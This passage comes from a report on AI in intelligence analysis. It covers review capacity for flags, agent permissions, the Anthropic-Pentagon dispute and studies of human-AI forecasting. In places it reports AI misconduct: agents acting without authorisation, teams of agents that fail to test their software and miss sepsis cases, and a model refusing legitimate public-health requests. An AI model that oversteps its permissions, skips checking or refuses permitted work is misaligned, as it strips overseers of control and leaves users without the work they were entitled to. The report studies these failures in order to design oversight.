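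Hiring another 22 linguists who know a rare dialect may be impossible. At four minutes per flag, the five analysts can check 450 flags a day, so the agency has to decide which flags they check.

The organisation could raise the classifier's threshold until only 450 flags a day remain, but it would then miss more calls that matter. Or the analysts could check a random sample of 450 flags a day. If 5 per cent of all flags are wrong, there are 120 errors a day, and the sample would contain about 22 of them. That is a good way to measure the error rate, but it would leave about 98 errors a day undetected.

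Ranking calls by how much harm a mistake could do uses the analysts' time better. They would start with calls that could support a warning of an attack or cast suspicion on a named person, and leave routine fuel orders until last. People have to write the ranking rules, because the classifier's score measures how closely a call resembles earlier examples, not the potential harm. The agency could also limit where it uses the classifier, for example to the three brigades nearest the border.

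A sensible daily mixture would be 400 flags chosen by consequence and 50 chosen at random from the rest. Over 20 working days the random checks would total 1,000, enough to estimate a 5 per cent error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. The other 1,950 flags each day should carry an "unchecked" label, and nobody should cite them until someone has listened to the call. If the agency can't accept leaving them unchecked, it is using the classifier for more work than its staff can supervise.

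### Reports of brief reviews in Gaza

The best-known account of hurried human review comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call described an Israeli system called Lavender that marked people as suspected militants. The report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the report, the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

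The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its rules required analysts to verify independently that each target met the definitions in international law and the military's own restrictions.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute from what is public. The six anonymous officers may not be typical, and the military's reply described its rules but gave no figure for the time spent on each target. Both accounts could be partly true, since an officer can have a duty to examine a target independently and still spend only 20 seconds on it. If the officers' figures are right, the check was close to useless, because about 100 of every 1,000 people marked would have been marked in error, and confirming that a target was a man would catch only the women among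 them.

The Gaza reports are weak evidence about the quality of AI-assisted assessments, because targeting differs from analysis. Once an officer approves a target, someone may be dead within minutes, whereas an assessment passes through editors and other agencies to a reader who may doubt it, and its authors can still correct it the next day. A targeting officer also usually has to answer yes or no about one person or building, under the laws of war, while an analyst can write that the evidence is unclear. The reports are much more relevant to any office where output has grown faster than the number of people checking it.

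Analysts' work can also be used in targeting. Suppose software proposes a link between two telephone numbers for a background paper, and another office copies the link into a file on a possible target. If the label marking it as unchecked isn't copied too, the officer who opens that file will mistake the software's guess for a finding.

The Pentagon is giving AI a larger part in targeting. Insurance Journal (2026), citing Bloomberg News, reported that the Pentagon's revised principles would let AI initiate action, a step that people now take, while people monitor it. Monitoring is weaker control than approval, because the action can go ahead if the person monitoring is slow or distracted.

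### What an agent may do without asking

An AI agent can act by itself, whereas software that only flags calls leaves any action to a person. An agency therefore needs to decide in advance which actions it allows an agent to take. The table is a proposal that lists five permissions, each with a named approver. An agency could divide the approvals differently.

| Permission | Example | Who approves | What the log records |
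|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Opens the 40 intercepts for the task | The analyst, when the task starts | Every file opened |
| Draft | Writes a summary in a private folder | The analyst, when the task starts | Every version, with its sources |
| Query | Searches other databases for the 4th Brigade | The unit's manager, for named databases and a fixed period | Search terms and results |
| Send | Asks a collector for more reporting | The analyst, for each message; a manager too if it leaves the agency | The message, the recipient and the approver |
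| Change | Corrects a record in a shared database | The database's owner, for each change | The record before and after, so that staff can restore it |

Querying comes after drafting because a search can do harm when it is run, while a private draft harms nobody until someone reads it. A search can bring up information about Americans, and the company that runs a commercial database can see what the agency searches for.

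Permissions that seem harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent that can both read top secret intercepts and send messages could leak the intercepts. The approver should therefore review all of an agent's permissions together. Permissions should also expire when the task ends. Otherwise, an agent that needed a database in March will still have access to it in December.

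Leading developers disclosed in 2026 that some of their own agents had acted without authorisation. Instructing an agent to respect these limits may therefore not be enough, so software has to enforce them. The agent must not be able to edit its own log, extend its own permissions or approve another agent's request.

Approval requests can create the same overload as flags. If agents send one manager 300 requests a day and each takes a minute, the manager will spend five hours approving them. It is better to let agents read and draft freely within a task and require individual approval only for messages and changes, which should be much rarer.

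### Why teams of agents check less

An agency may split a job among several agents, with one to translate, one to count fuel deliveries and one to write the memo. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents across 12 tasks. The teams behaved less ethically, although developers had trained the underlying models to follow ethical rules.

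*Aligning AI Teams*, a follow-up from November, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), looked for the reason. In one task, agents built software to decide which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less. Because 28 patients had sepsis, it had to treat at least 27 to meet the first target. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445, so the agents had to choose between catching cases and saving money.

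The researchers gave the task to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with two other recent models, and 5 points or less with two less capable ones. In another task, keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points with the other four models. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, therefore doesn't predict how a team will behave.

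Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility, which happens when each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. On the sepsis task, agents in teams mostly kept to their assigned parts. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem if they did discover it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The explanation fits the news task less well, because the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap there with only one of the five models.

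Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with the newer models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. Making one agent the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and with the power to change any part of it, worked better. On average, teams with a lead caught 26 percentage points more sepsis cases than ordinary teams. A document in which the project manager set out the safety requirements added 15 points when used alone, apparently by making the agents more cautious rather than by making them test more. Teams with both caught 32 points more than ordinary teams.

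Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's Claude models, and some of the researchers work for Anthropic. A Claude model also classified the agents' behaviour from their transcripts. It was given each run's outcome, which could have biased its classifications. The programmers in the ordinary team couldn't message one another, which probably made a shared problem easy to miss. None of the tasks involved intelligence work. Still, the same pattern could plausibly occur with the fuel memo. The translation could be fair and the count correct without any agent having compared the finished memo with the intercepts.

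An agency could try the same remedy by making one agent the lead, with the job of checking the memo against its sources, and by writing down the requirements the memo must meet, such as counting no source twice. The lead would need permission to change anything in the team's working folder, but only there. An analyst still has to be responsible for the memo, because the lead can miss errors, just as the agents it checks can.

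### When a fault appears

Suppose an agency installs a new version of its translation model on 3 March, and the new version drops "not" when translating one dialect. On 9 March a linguist notices that the model has translated a quartermaster's refusal to collect fuel as agreement. She sends the example to the staff who handle faults. They run the model on 50 other recordings to see whether the error recurs, and find that it drops "not" in six of them.

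The duty manager immediately suspends the model for that dialect and restores the old version. Suspending it for every language would be safer but could leave other teams without translations during a crisis, so the manager first asks for a quick test of the most used languages.

The agency must then find out what the fault has affected. The model last passed its tests on 20 February. If staff have a record that the version changed on 3 March, they can start checking from that date. Without one, they have to suspect all 17 days of translations since the tests. The logs show 1,400 translations in the dialect since 3 March, of which analysts cited 60 in nine assessments. Linguists retranslate those 60 first. They find seven missing negatives, and two of the nine assessments need a different judgement.

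Readers of those two assessments need an explanation as well as a corrected file. The president's adviser should hear what the paper said, what the analysts now think and why they changed their minds, by telephone if a decision might be made that day. Readers of the other seven need only a short note. The agency should also tell any other agency that uses the model. Finally, testers rerun the acceptance test with the failed sentences added, and the new version stays off until it passes.

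ODNI's directive sets no deadline for dealing with inaccurate outputs and doesn't specify these steps. It requires the IC's chief AI officer to establish procedures for sharing information within the community and with the Pentagon when a contractor's AI system shows risks to safety, security or trustworthiness. Memorandum 11 defines "AI incident response" to include preparation, detection and recovery, and to cover both accidents and attacks. An agency could prepare by rehearsing the whole procedure once or twice a year, because staff who first try to trace nine assessments during a real crisis will probably find that a log is missing.

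### Suppliers that set limits

An agency can manage its own staff and agents well and still depend on a company that could change or withdraw the model. This dependence became a legal question in 2026, in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's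 technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate it a supply chain risk, which shut it out of defence work.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

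The government's main argument was about trust. Its lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that distrusts a company can simply stop buying from it. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, makes the strongest version of the government's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It argues that a supplier that can withhold, alter or set conditions on access creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

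Two courts reached different results under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She found that the limits on use existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically and had no access to the systems once the government had installed them. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation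 of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

#### The ban on vendor shut-off

Memorandum 11, which Trump signed while the cases were under way, adopts the government's position on who controls a system in use. Its ban on unapproved changes by suppliers also covers shutting a system off or degrading it. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies may make exceptions of up to a year for important needs, but the agency head must report each exception to two White House officials within 30 days.

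In Nguyen and Horowitz's article, Nguyen says the ban settles who controls a system in use, but not who decides which uses are lawful. Horowitz asks what the United States gains by depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies.

The government is right in principle about control of a working system, because an analyst shouldn't lose a translation model in the middle of a crisis when a company changes its mind. But the record before Judge Lin did not show that Anthropic could have cut off a model in this way, and she noted in her order that the government had backed away from its claim that the company kept backdoor access.

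A model can refuse requests even when nobody has switched it off. In 2025, an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service. A model could also refuse an intelligence analyst's questions about nerve agents. Testers should include sensitive but legitimate requests in the acceptance test and repeat them with each new version.

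The ban also needs an exception for emergencies. A government official must be available at any hour to approve a shutdown if a supplier discovers that its model is exposing secret data. The ban also doesn't stop analysts' own leaders from withdrawing a model, as the Pentagon began to do with Claude in this dispute. In either case, it would help to have a second model from another company already tested on the same task.

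### How much risk to accept

CIA director John Ratcliffe argues for taking "smart risks" because waiting is dangerous too. In the June speech published by the CIA, he said that buying a new technology for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months, followed by at least nine months of security assessment, by which time the technology was often out of date. The agency now aims to complete most purchases within six months, and had made nearly 400 in half a year. Ratcliffe also wants to delegate authority to the lowest possible level, so that the people closest to a problem make the decisions.

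He has a good argument against delay, since a linguist with a three-year-old translation model may make more mistakes than one with a new model that still has a few unknown faults. Delegation can also strengthen control if the person closest to the problem has the authority to stop a system as well as buy one.

His plan to "course correct as we go" is harder to apply to analysis, because an agency can correct only the errors it notices. Four hundred purchases in six months is about 15 a week. Even if only a few involve AI, each of those needs testers, trained users and someone to receive fault reports. A new translation tool is a reasonable risk if linguists check a sample every day and the old version is still available. Letting an AI agent send requests to human sources is a much worse risk, because the first sign of a mistake might be a source's arrest.

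## Measuring whether analysts and AI do better together

Ratcliffe's case for taking risks with new tools assumes that analysts do better work with them. An agency can test this by giving the same questions to analysts alone, to the AI system alone and to analysts who use the system. Without the AI-alone test, the agency can't tell whether its analysts improve the system's answers or make them worse, so the test is useful even though nobody plans to send the president's adviser an answer that no analyst has checked.

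*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes "human augmentation", in which a person with AI does better than a person alone, from "human-AI synergy", in which the combination also does better than the AI alone. Augmentation is much easier to achieve, because an analyst who copied every answer from a better system would show it without contributing anything.

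### Scoring three forecasts

The Brier score measures how close a set of forecasts came to what happened. Each forecast is a probability from 0 to 1, and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. A lower score is better, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Suppose an analyst and a model each answer three questions about the threatened attack, and the team averages their two answers to each question.

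| Question | Outcome | Analyst | Model | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the 4th Brigade leave its barracks this week? | Yes | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Will the government close the border? | No | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Will the army call up its reserves? | Yes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.137** | **0.100** | **0.111** |

The analyst's squared gaps are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.16, which average 0.137. The averaged forecasts are more accurate than the analyst's but not the model's, so the pair shows augmentation without synergy. If only accuracy on these questions mattered, the team should have used the model's forecasts.

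The averaged forecasts' score always equals the mean of the two individual scores minus a quarter of the average squared difference between the two sets of forecasts. Here the mean score is 0.118, and the forecasts differ by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, which lowers it by only 0.0075. With the same individual scores, the analyst and the model would have had to differ by about 0.27 on a typical question for their average to beat the model. Averaging helps most when two forecasters are about equally good and make different mistakes.

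The pair could still have achieved synergy in another way, because the analyst was closer than the model on the reserves. An analyst who accepted the model's first two answers and kept their own third would have scored 0.070, better than either alone. To do that, the analyst would have had to know when to defer to the model. Calibrated trust helps, but the National Academies committee notes that it doesn't guarantee better performance by itself.

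### Missed warnings, time and coverage

A forecaster can get a good Brier score while failing to warn of attacks. Suppose an agency asks 100 times whether an army will attack within a month, and it attacks twice. A forecaster who answers 2 per cent every time scores 0.0196, which looks very good, but has warned nobody. Another forecaster gives 60 per cent for both attacks and for five months without an attack, and 2 per cent for the rest. This forecaster warned of both attacks and raised five false alarms, but scores slightly worse, at 0.0216. An agency should therefore count missed warnings and false alarms separately, and decide beforehand what probability counts as a warning.

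The time measured should include any checking the output needs. Coverage is the share of important reports the analyst found, or the share of a region's questions the team answered. Better coverage can be a good reason to use AI even if accuracy stays the same, since a team that can watch only three brigades may miss an attack by a fourth.

### What the experiments show

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary, to compare tasks as different as reading X-rays and writing. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better, by 0.23.

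The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people were more accurate, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that shows both patterns with the same basic design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55 per cent right, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone got 81 per cent right, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

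Combinations also did worse when people chose from fixed options than when they created something, such as a text or an image. The creative tasks showed a gain of 0.19, but with only 34 results, this could be due to chance. Drafting might therefore benefit more from collaboration than deciding whether a vehicle is a tanker, but a well-written draft can still have the wrong conclusion.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, so the results might have been out of date. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results, about one in eleven, included a measurement of the AI alone, so most of this research can't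 show whether the people added anything.

The update found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, which supports choosing tasks one by one. But this is a correlation, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. AI agents also carried out the review, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers, and the researchers audited only 30 papers at each of three stages. A serious error in the overall finding is less likely because it closely matches the 2024 result, which people compiled by hand from almost entirely different studies.

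#### Did the experiments give people a fair chance?

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) think the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most participants had no chance to learn. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that a typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 items, and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any of their conditions.

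With feedback, people and AI together did 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone. Without feedback, they did 0.17 worse, though either figure could be due to chance. When the AI also explained its answers, the combination did 0.30 better with feedback and 0.31 worse without it. This fits the finding that explanations alone make people accept wrong answers more often. But the 0.30 gain is based on 24 results, and no study varied the feedback itself, so something else could have caused the difference.

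If Berger and colleagues are right, even experienced analysts who wait months to learn whether a warning was correct could get results with AI similar to those in laboratory studies without feedback.

Other experiments show that synergy is possible even when the AI outperforms people. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people's majority votes were less accurate than an AI's ratings, but a method that combined both was more accurate than the AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5 per cent of questions correctly, and people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the AI couldn't answer by itself, so they weren't only copying. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and people may have less to add to a current model's answers.

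The effect on a whole office can differ from the effect on each analyst. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites research in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but the group less accurate. This can happen because analysts who consult the same model make more similar forecasts, so less of their error cancels out when the forecasts are averaged. An agency that relies on dissent between teams should therefore also measure how far their judgements converge once they share a tool.

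### Forecasters against machines

Forecasting is the part of analysis where researchers can compare people and AI most precisely, and the results have changed very quickly. Models from 2023 often did about as well as random guessing, according to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025). The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing test called ForecastBench. Superforecasters were still clearly ahead on 20 April 2026, by 70.9 to 67.9 on an index where higher is better, according to a copy of the rankings in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026).

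By July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters on prediction-market questions, which often concern one-off events.

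Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment is a forecasting firm with an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair, and the institute itself lists the old baseline as a caveat. A newer comparison avoids the problem by having people and AI programs forecast in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI programs by 0.26 points a question, a lead so small that it could easily be chance. The lead was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

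The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions of this kind. Four of the ten professionals outscored every individual program, so an agency with exceptional forecasters should keep them. It should also be selective about which programs it uses, because a team of all 274 did about 12 points worse than the professionals and far worse than the team of ten.

These contests resemble only part of an analyst's work. Their questions have clear answers, a deadline and usually plenty of public information. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions but considers it an open question whether it does so on conditional ones. The president's adviser asks conditional questions all the time, for example whether a public warning would make the attack less likely. If the government issues the warning, nobody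 can observe what would have happened without it.

The contests also compared people with machines, whereas an agency needs to know how well people do when they work with machines. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) tested people alone, models alone and the two together on 30 live market questions. Of 26 teams of three people, 12 worked without AI and 14 used one of four models. The people's own abilities predicted how well the mixed teams did, and the models' benchmark scores did not. That finding is plausible, but only three or four teams used each model, which is too few to rule out a real difference between models.

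### What American agencies have published

The nearest thing to a public government test is the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which the IC's research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), finished in May 2020. One of its systems, SAGE, let people see a machine's forecast before making their own. It then combined human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to forecasters with better records. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Ward and Galstyan, 2024) reports that the competition involved 1,085 users and 398 real questions.

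IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* states that the programme improved accuracy by 10 per cent over the best human-only methods. The trial was large and had an outside tester, the research organisation MITRE, so this is good evidence of augmentation, but it isn't evidence of synergy because the baseline was people alone. The machines were also mostly statistical models that extended past trends, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for a language model that reads the news.

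A later IARPA programme, REASON, comes closer to analysts' daily work. It set out to build software that, at the press of a button, would point out weaknesses in a draft assessment's reasoning and evidence the analyst had missed, including evidence against the conclusion. According to DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*, the programme's manager, Steven Rieber, wanted something quicker than the structured techniques he used to teach, because analysts had told him they didn't have time for them.

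IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) said that independent testers would determine whether the software helps analysts find valuable evidence and write better reports. No results appear to be public. The work may not be finished, since teams submitted their proposals in May 2023 and the two planned phases last three and a half years in total. Good results would show only that analysts do better with the software than without it. They would not show whether the combination beats AI alone, because IARPA's *Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online* rules out software that writes complete reports, so there would be no AI-only report to compare.

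That choice made sense at the time. Rieber said in early 2023 that machines able to write full assessments better than people were "still a long way off". The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) had planned for a partnership built on human abilities that "presumably no machine could ever replace". Now that the CIA has generated a report with AI, a new test should include the machine working alone.

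Agencies mostly publish project counts, user numbers and time saved, without error rates for people, machines or both together. Published studies with real analysts have similar gaps. *SmartBook* asked ten analysts and two Canadian decision-makers about its AI-written reports, and 70 per cent strongly agreed that most analysts would learn the system very quickly. A tool can be easy to learn and still lead analysts to worse judgements. If agencies hold better figures in secret, they could publish the method and the size of the improvement without revealing the questions.

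### When the AI does better alone

Suppose an agency finds the hotel-review pattern in its own work: a model sorts 73 messages in 100 correctly, and analysts using the model sort 69 correctly. Keeping analysts in the process then adds 40 errors per 1,000 messages. A manager who keeps them there because it feels safer is responsible for those errors too. For routine sorting, the agency could instead let the model decide and have people check samples.

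An agency has good reasons to keep a person in charge of warnings of war, even if this lowers average accuracy somewhat. An opponent may be feeding the model false reports, or the analyst may know something from a human source that the model isn't allowed to see. The adviser also needs someone who can explain the judgement and answer questions about it. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a reasonable goal where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. But keeping a person in charge to guard against rare disasters is justified only if analysts catch the model's worst failures, which an agency can test using past cases of deception.

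An analyst can be accountable for a model's forecast without changing it, by answering for the question, the evidence the model received and the decision to rely on the result. The assessment could also give both figures: "The model estimates a 70 per cent chance of an attack. The analysts estimate 45 per cent, because they doubt the agent who reported the order." The adviser then sees the disagreement and the reason for it, which a blended figure of 57 per cent would hide.

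Each time an analyst overrules the model, the software should save the model's forecast and the analyst's reason. Suppose analysts change 50 of 400 forecasts, and the changed forecasts score 0.21 when the originals would have scored 0.17 (lower is better). The changes made the forecasts worse overall, but the agency may find from the recorded reasons that changes based on secret reporting helped and those based on a general feeling did harm. It could then keep allowing changes based on secret reporting and require a colleague's agreement for those based on a general feeling.

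### A trial on past cases

An agency could run a trial with 24 analysts and 40 closed questions, such as whether a particular army crossed a border within 30 days. It should choose the questions by a fixed rule, such as using every border alert from a given period. If staff pick memorable cases, nearly all will end in an attack, and a forecaster could get the top score by always predicting one.

For each question, the organisers assemble the reports available on a certain date. Half the analysts answer the first 20 questions alone and the other 20 with AI, and the other half do the reverse. Each question gets 12 answers with AI and 12 without, and no analyst sees a question twice. Half of each group should start with the AI questions, in case practice or tiredness affects the results. At 45 minutes a question, each analyst needs 30 hours.

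Before the trial, everyone practises with the tool on ten other cases and learns the outcomes, to address Berger and colleagues' objection. The model also answers every question 12 times on its own, using the same reports. ForecastBench has a useful precaution against hidden human help. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), it gave people seven days to answer but sent the questions to teams running language models only 24 hours before the deadline, which left those teams little time to steer the models.

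The agency should also average the unaided analysts' forecasts with the model's, which takes no extra work. Berger and colleagues point out that synergy is well documented when researchers combine independent human and AI judgements statistically. If the simple average beats analysts who work with the tool, the agency should collect the two judgements separately.

#### Keeping the answers out of the test

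A model may already know how a past crisis ended. *AI forecasting in 2026* distrusts several claims that AI had beaten superforecasters for this reason, because they relied on questions whose answers were already known, and many of the papers admitted to leaks. As in tests of the system alone, the safest cases are secret or more recent than the model's training data. An agency can take three further precautions:

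- Switch off web search, and check that no document in the file was edited after the cut-off date or written with hindsight.
- Ask the model for the outcome without giving it any reports. If it answers correctly and in detail, drop the question.
- Reverse the key evidence in a few cases. A model that still predicts what really happened is probably remembering it.

Analysts who worked on a crisis will also know its outcome, but those who know nothing about the region can't provide a fair test of expertise. The best compromise may be to test regional specialists who joined after the event, use obscure cases, and ask at the end whether the participants recognised any.

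#### Reading the results

The table shows invented results for such a trial, in which eight of the 40 questions ended in an attack.

| Measure | Analysts alone | AI alone | Analysts with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Analyst's time per question | 45 minutes | None | 35 minutes |
| Important reports found | 60% | 85% | 90% |
| Forecasts below 20% when an attack followed | 30% | 12% | 15% |

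The precision of these comparisons depends mainly on the number of questions, because 12 analysts who read the same misleading report will tend to make the same mistake. If the difference between two ways of working typically varies by about 0.1 from question to question, a trial with 40 questions can measure the average difference to within about 0.03. The analysts' improvement of 0.04 is larger than that margin, so the tool helps them. But the 0.01 gap between the model's forecasts with and without the analysts is too small for the trial to determine whether they make those forecasts better or worse. Measuring it would take about 400 questions, which several agencies could share.

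Missed warnings are even harder to compare, because all the figures in the last row come from eight attacks. The agency could reasonably adopt the tool based on these results, but it should not yet decide who makes the final decision on a warning.

For questions with no clear outcome, reviewers can grade written assessments without knowing which ones involved AI. The criteria in Directive 203 are the obvious choice, but Marcoci and colleagues ran the first empirical test of them on invented reasoning problems and warn against assuming that they work. At least two people should therefore grade each assessment separately, and the agency should report how often they agree.

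After the trial, the agency can test forecasts of future events. As Epoch AI notes of ForecastBench, a model can't have learned an outcome that doesn't exist yet. Every Monday, analysts and the model could each record forecasts on a few questions whose answers will be known within two months, before seeing the other's forecasts. Five questions a week would yield 260 in a year, all testing current models on the team's own subjects.
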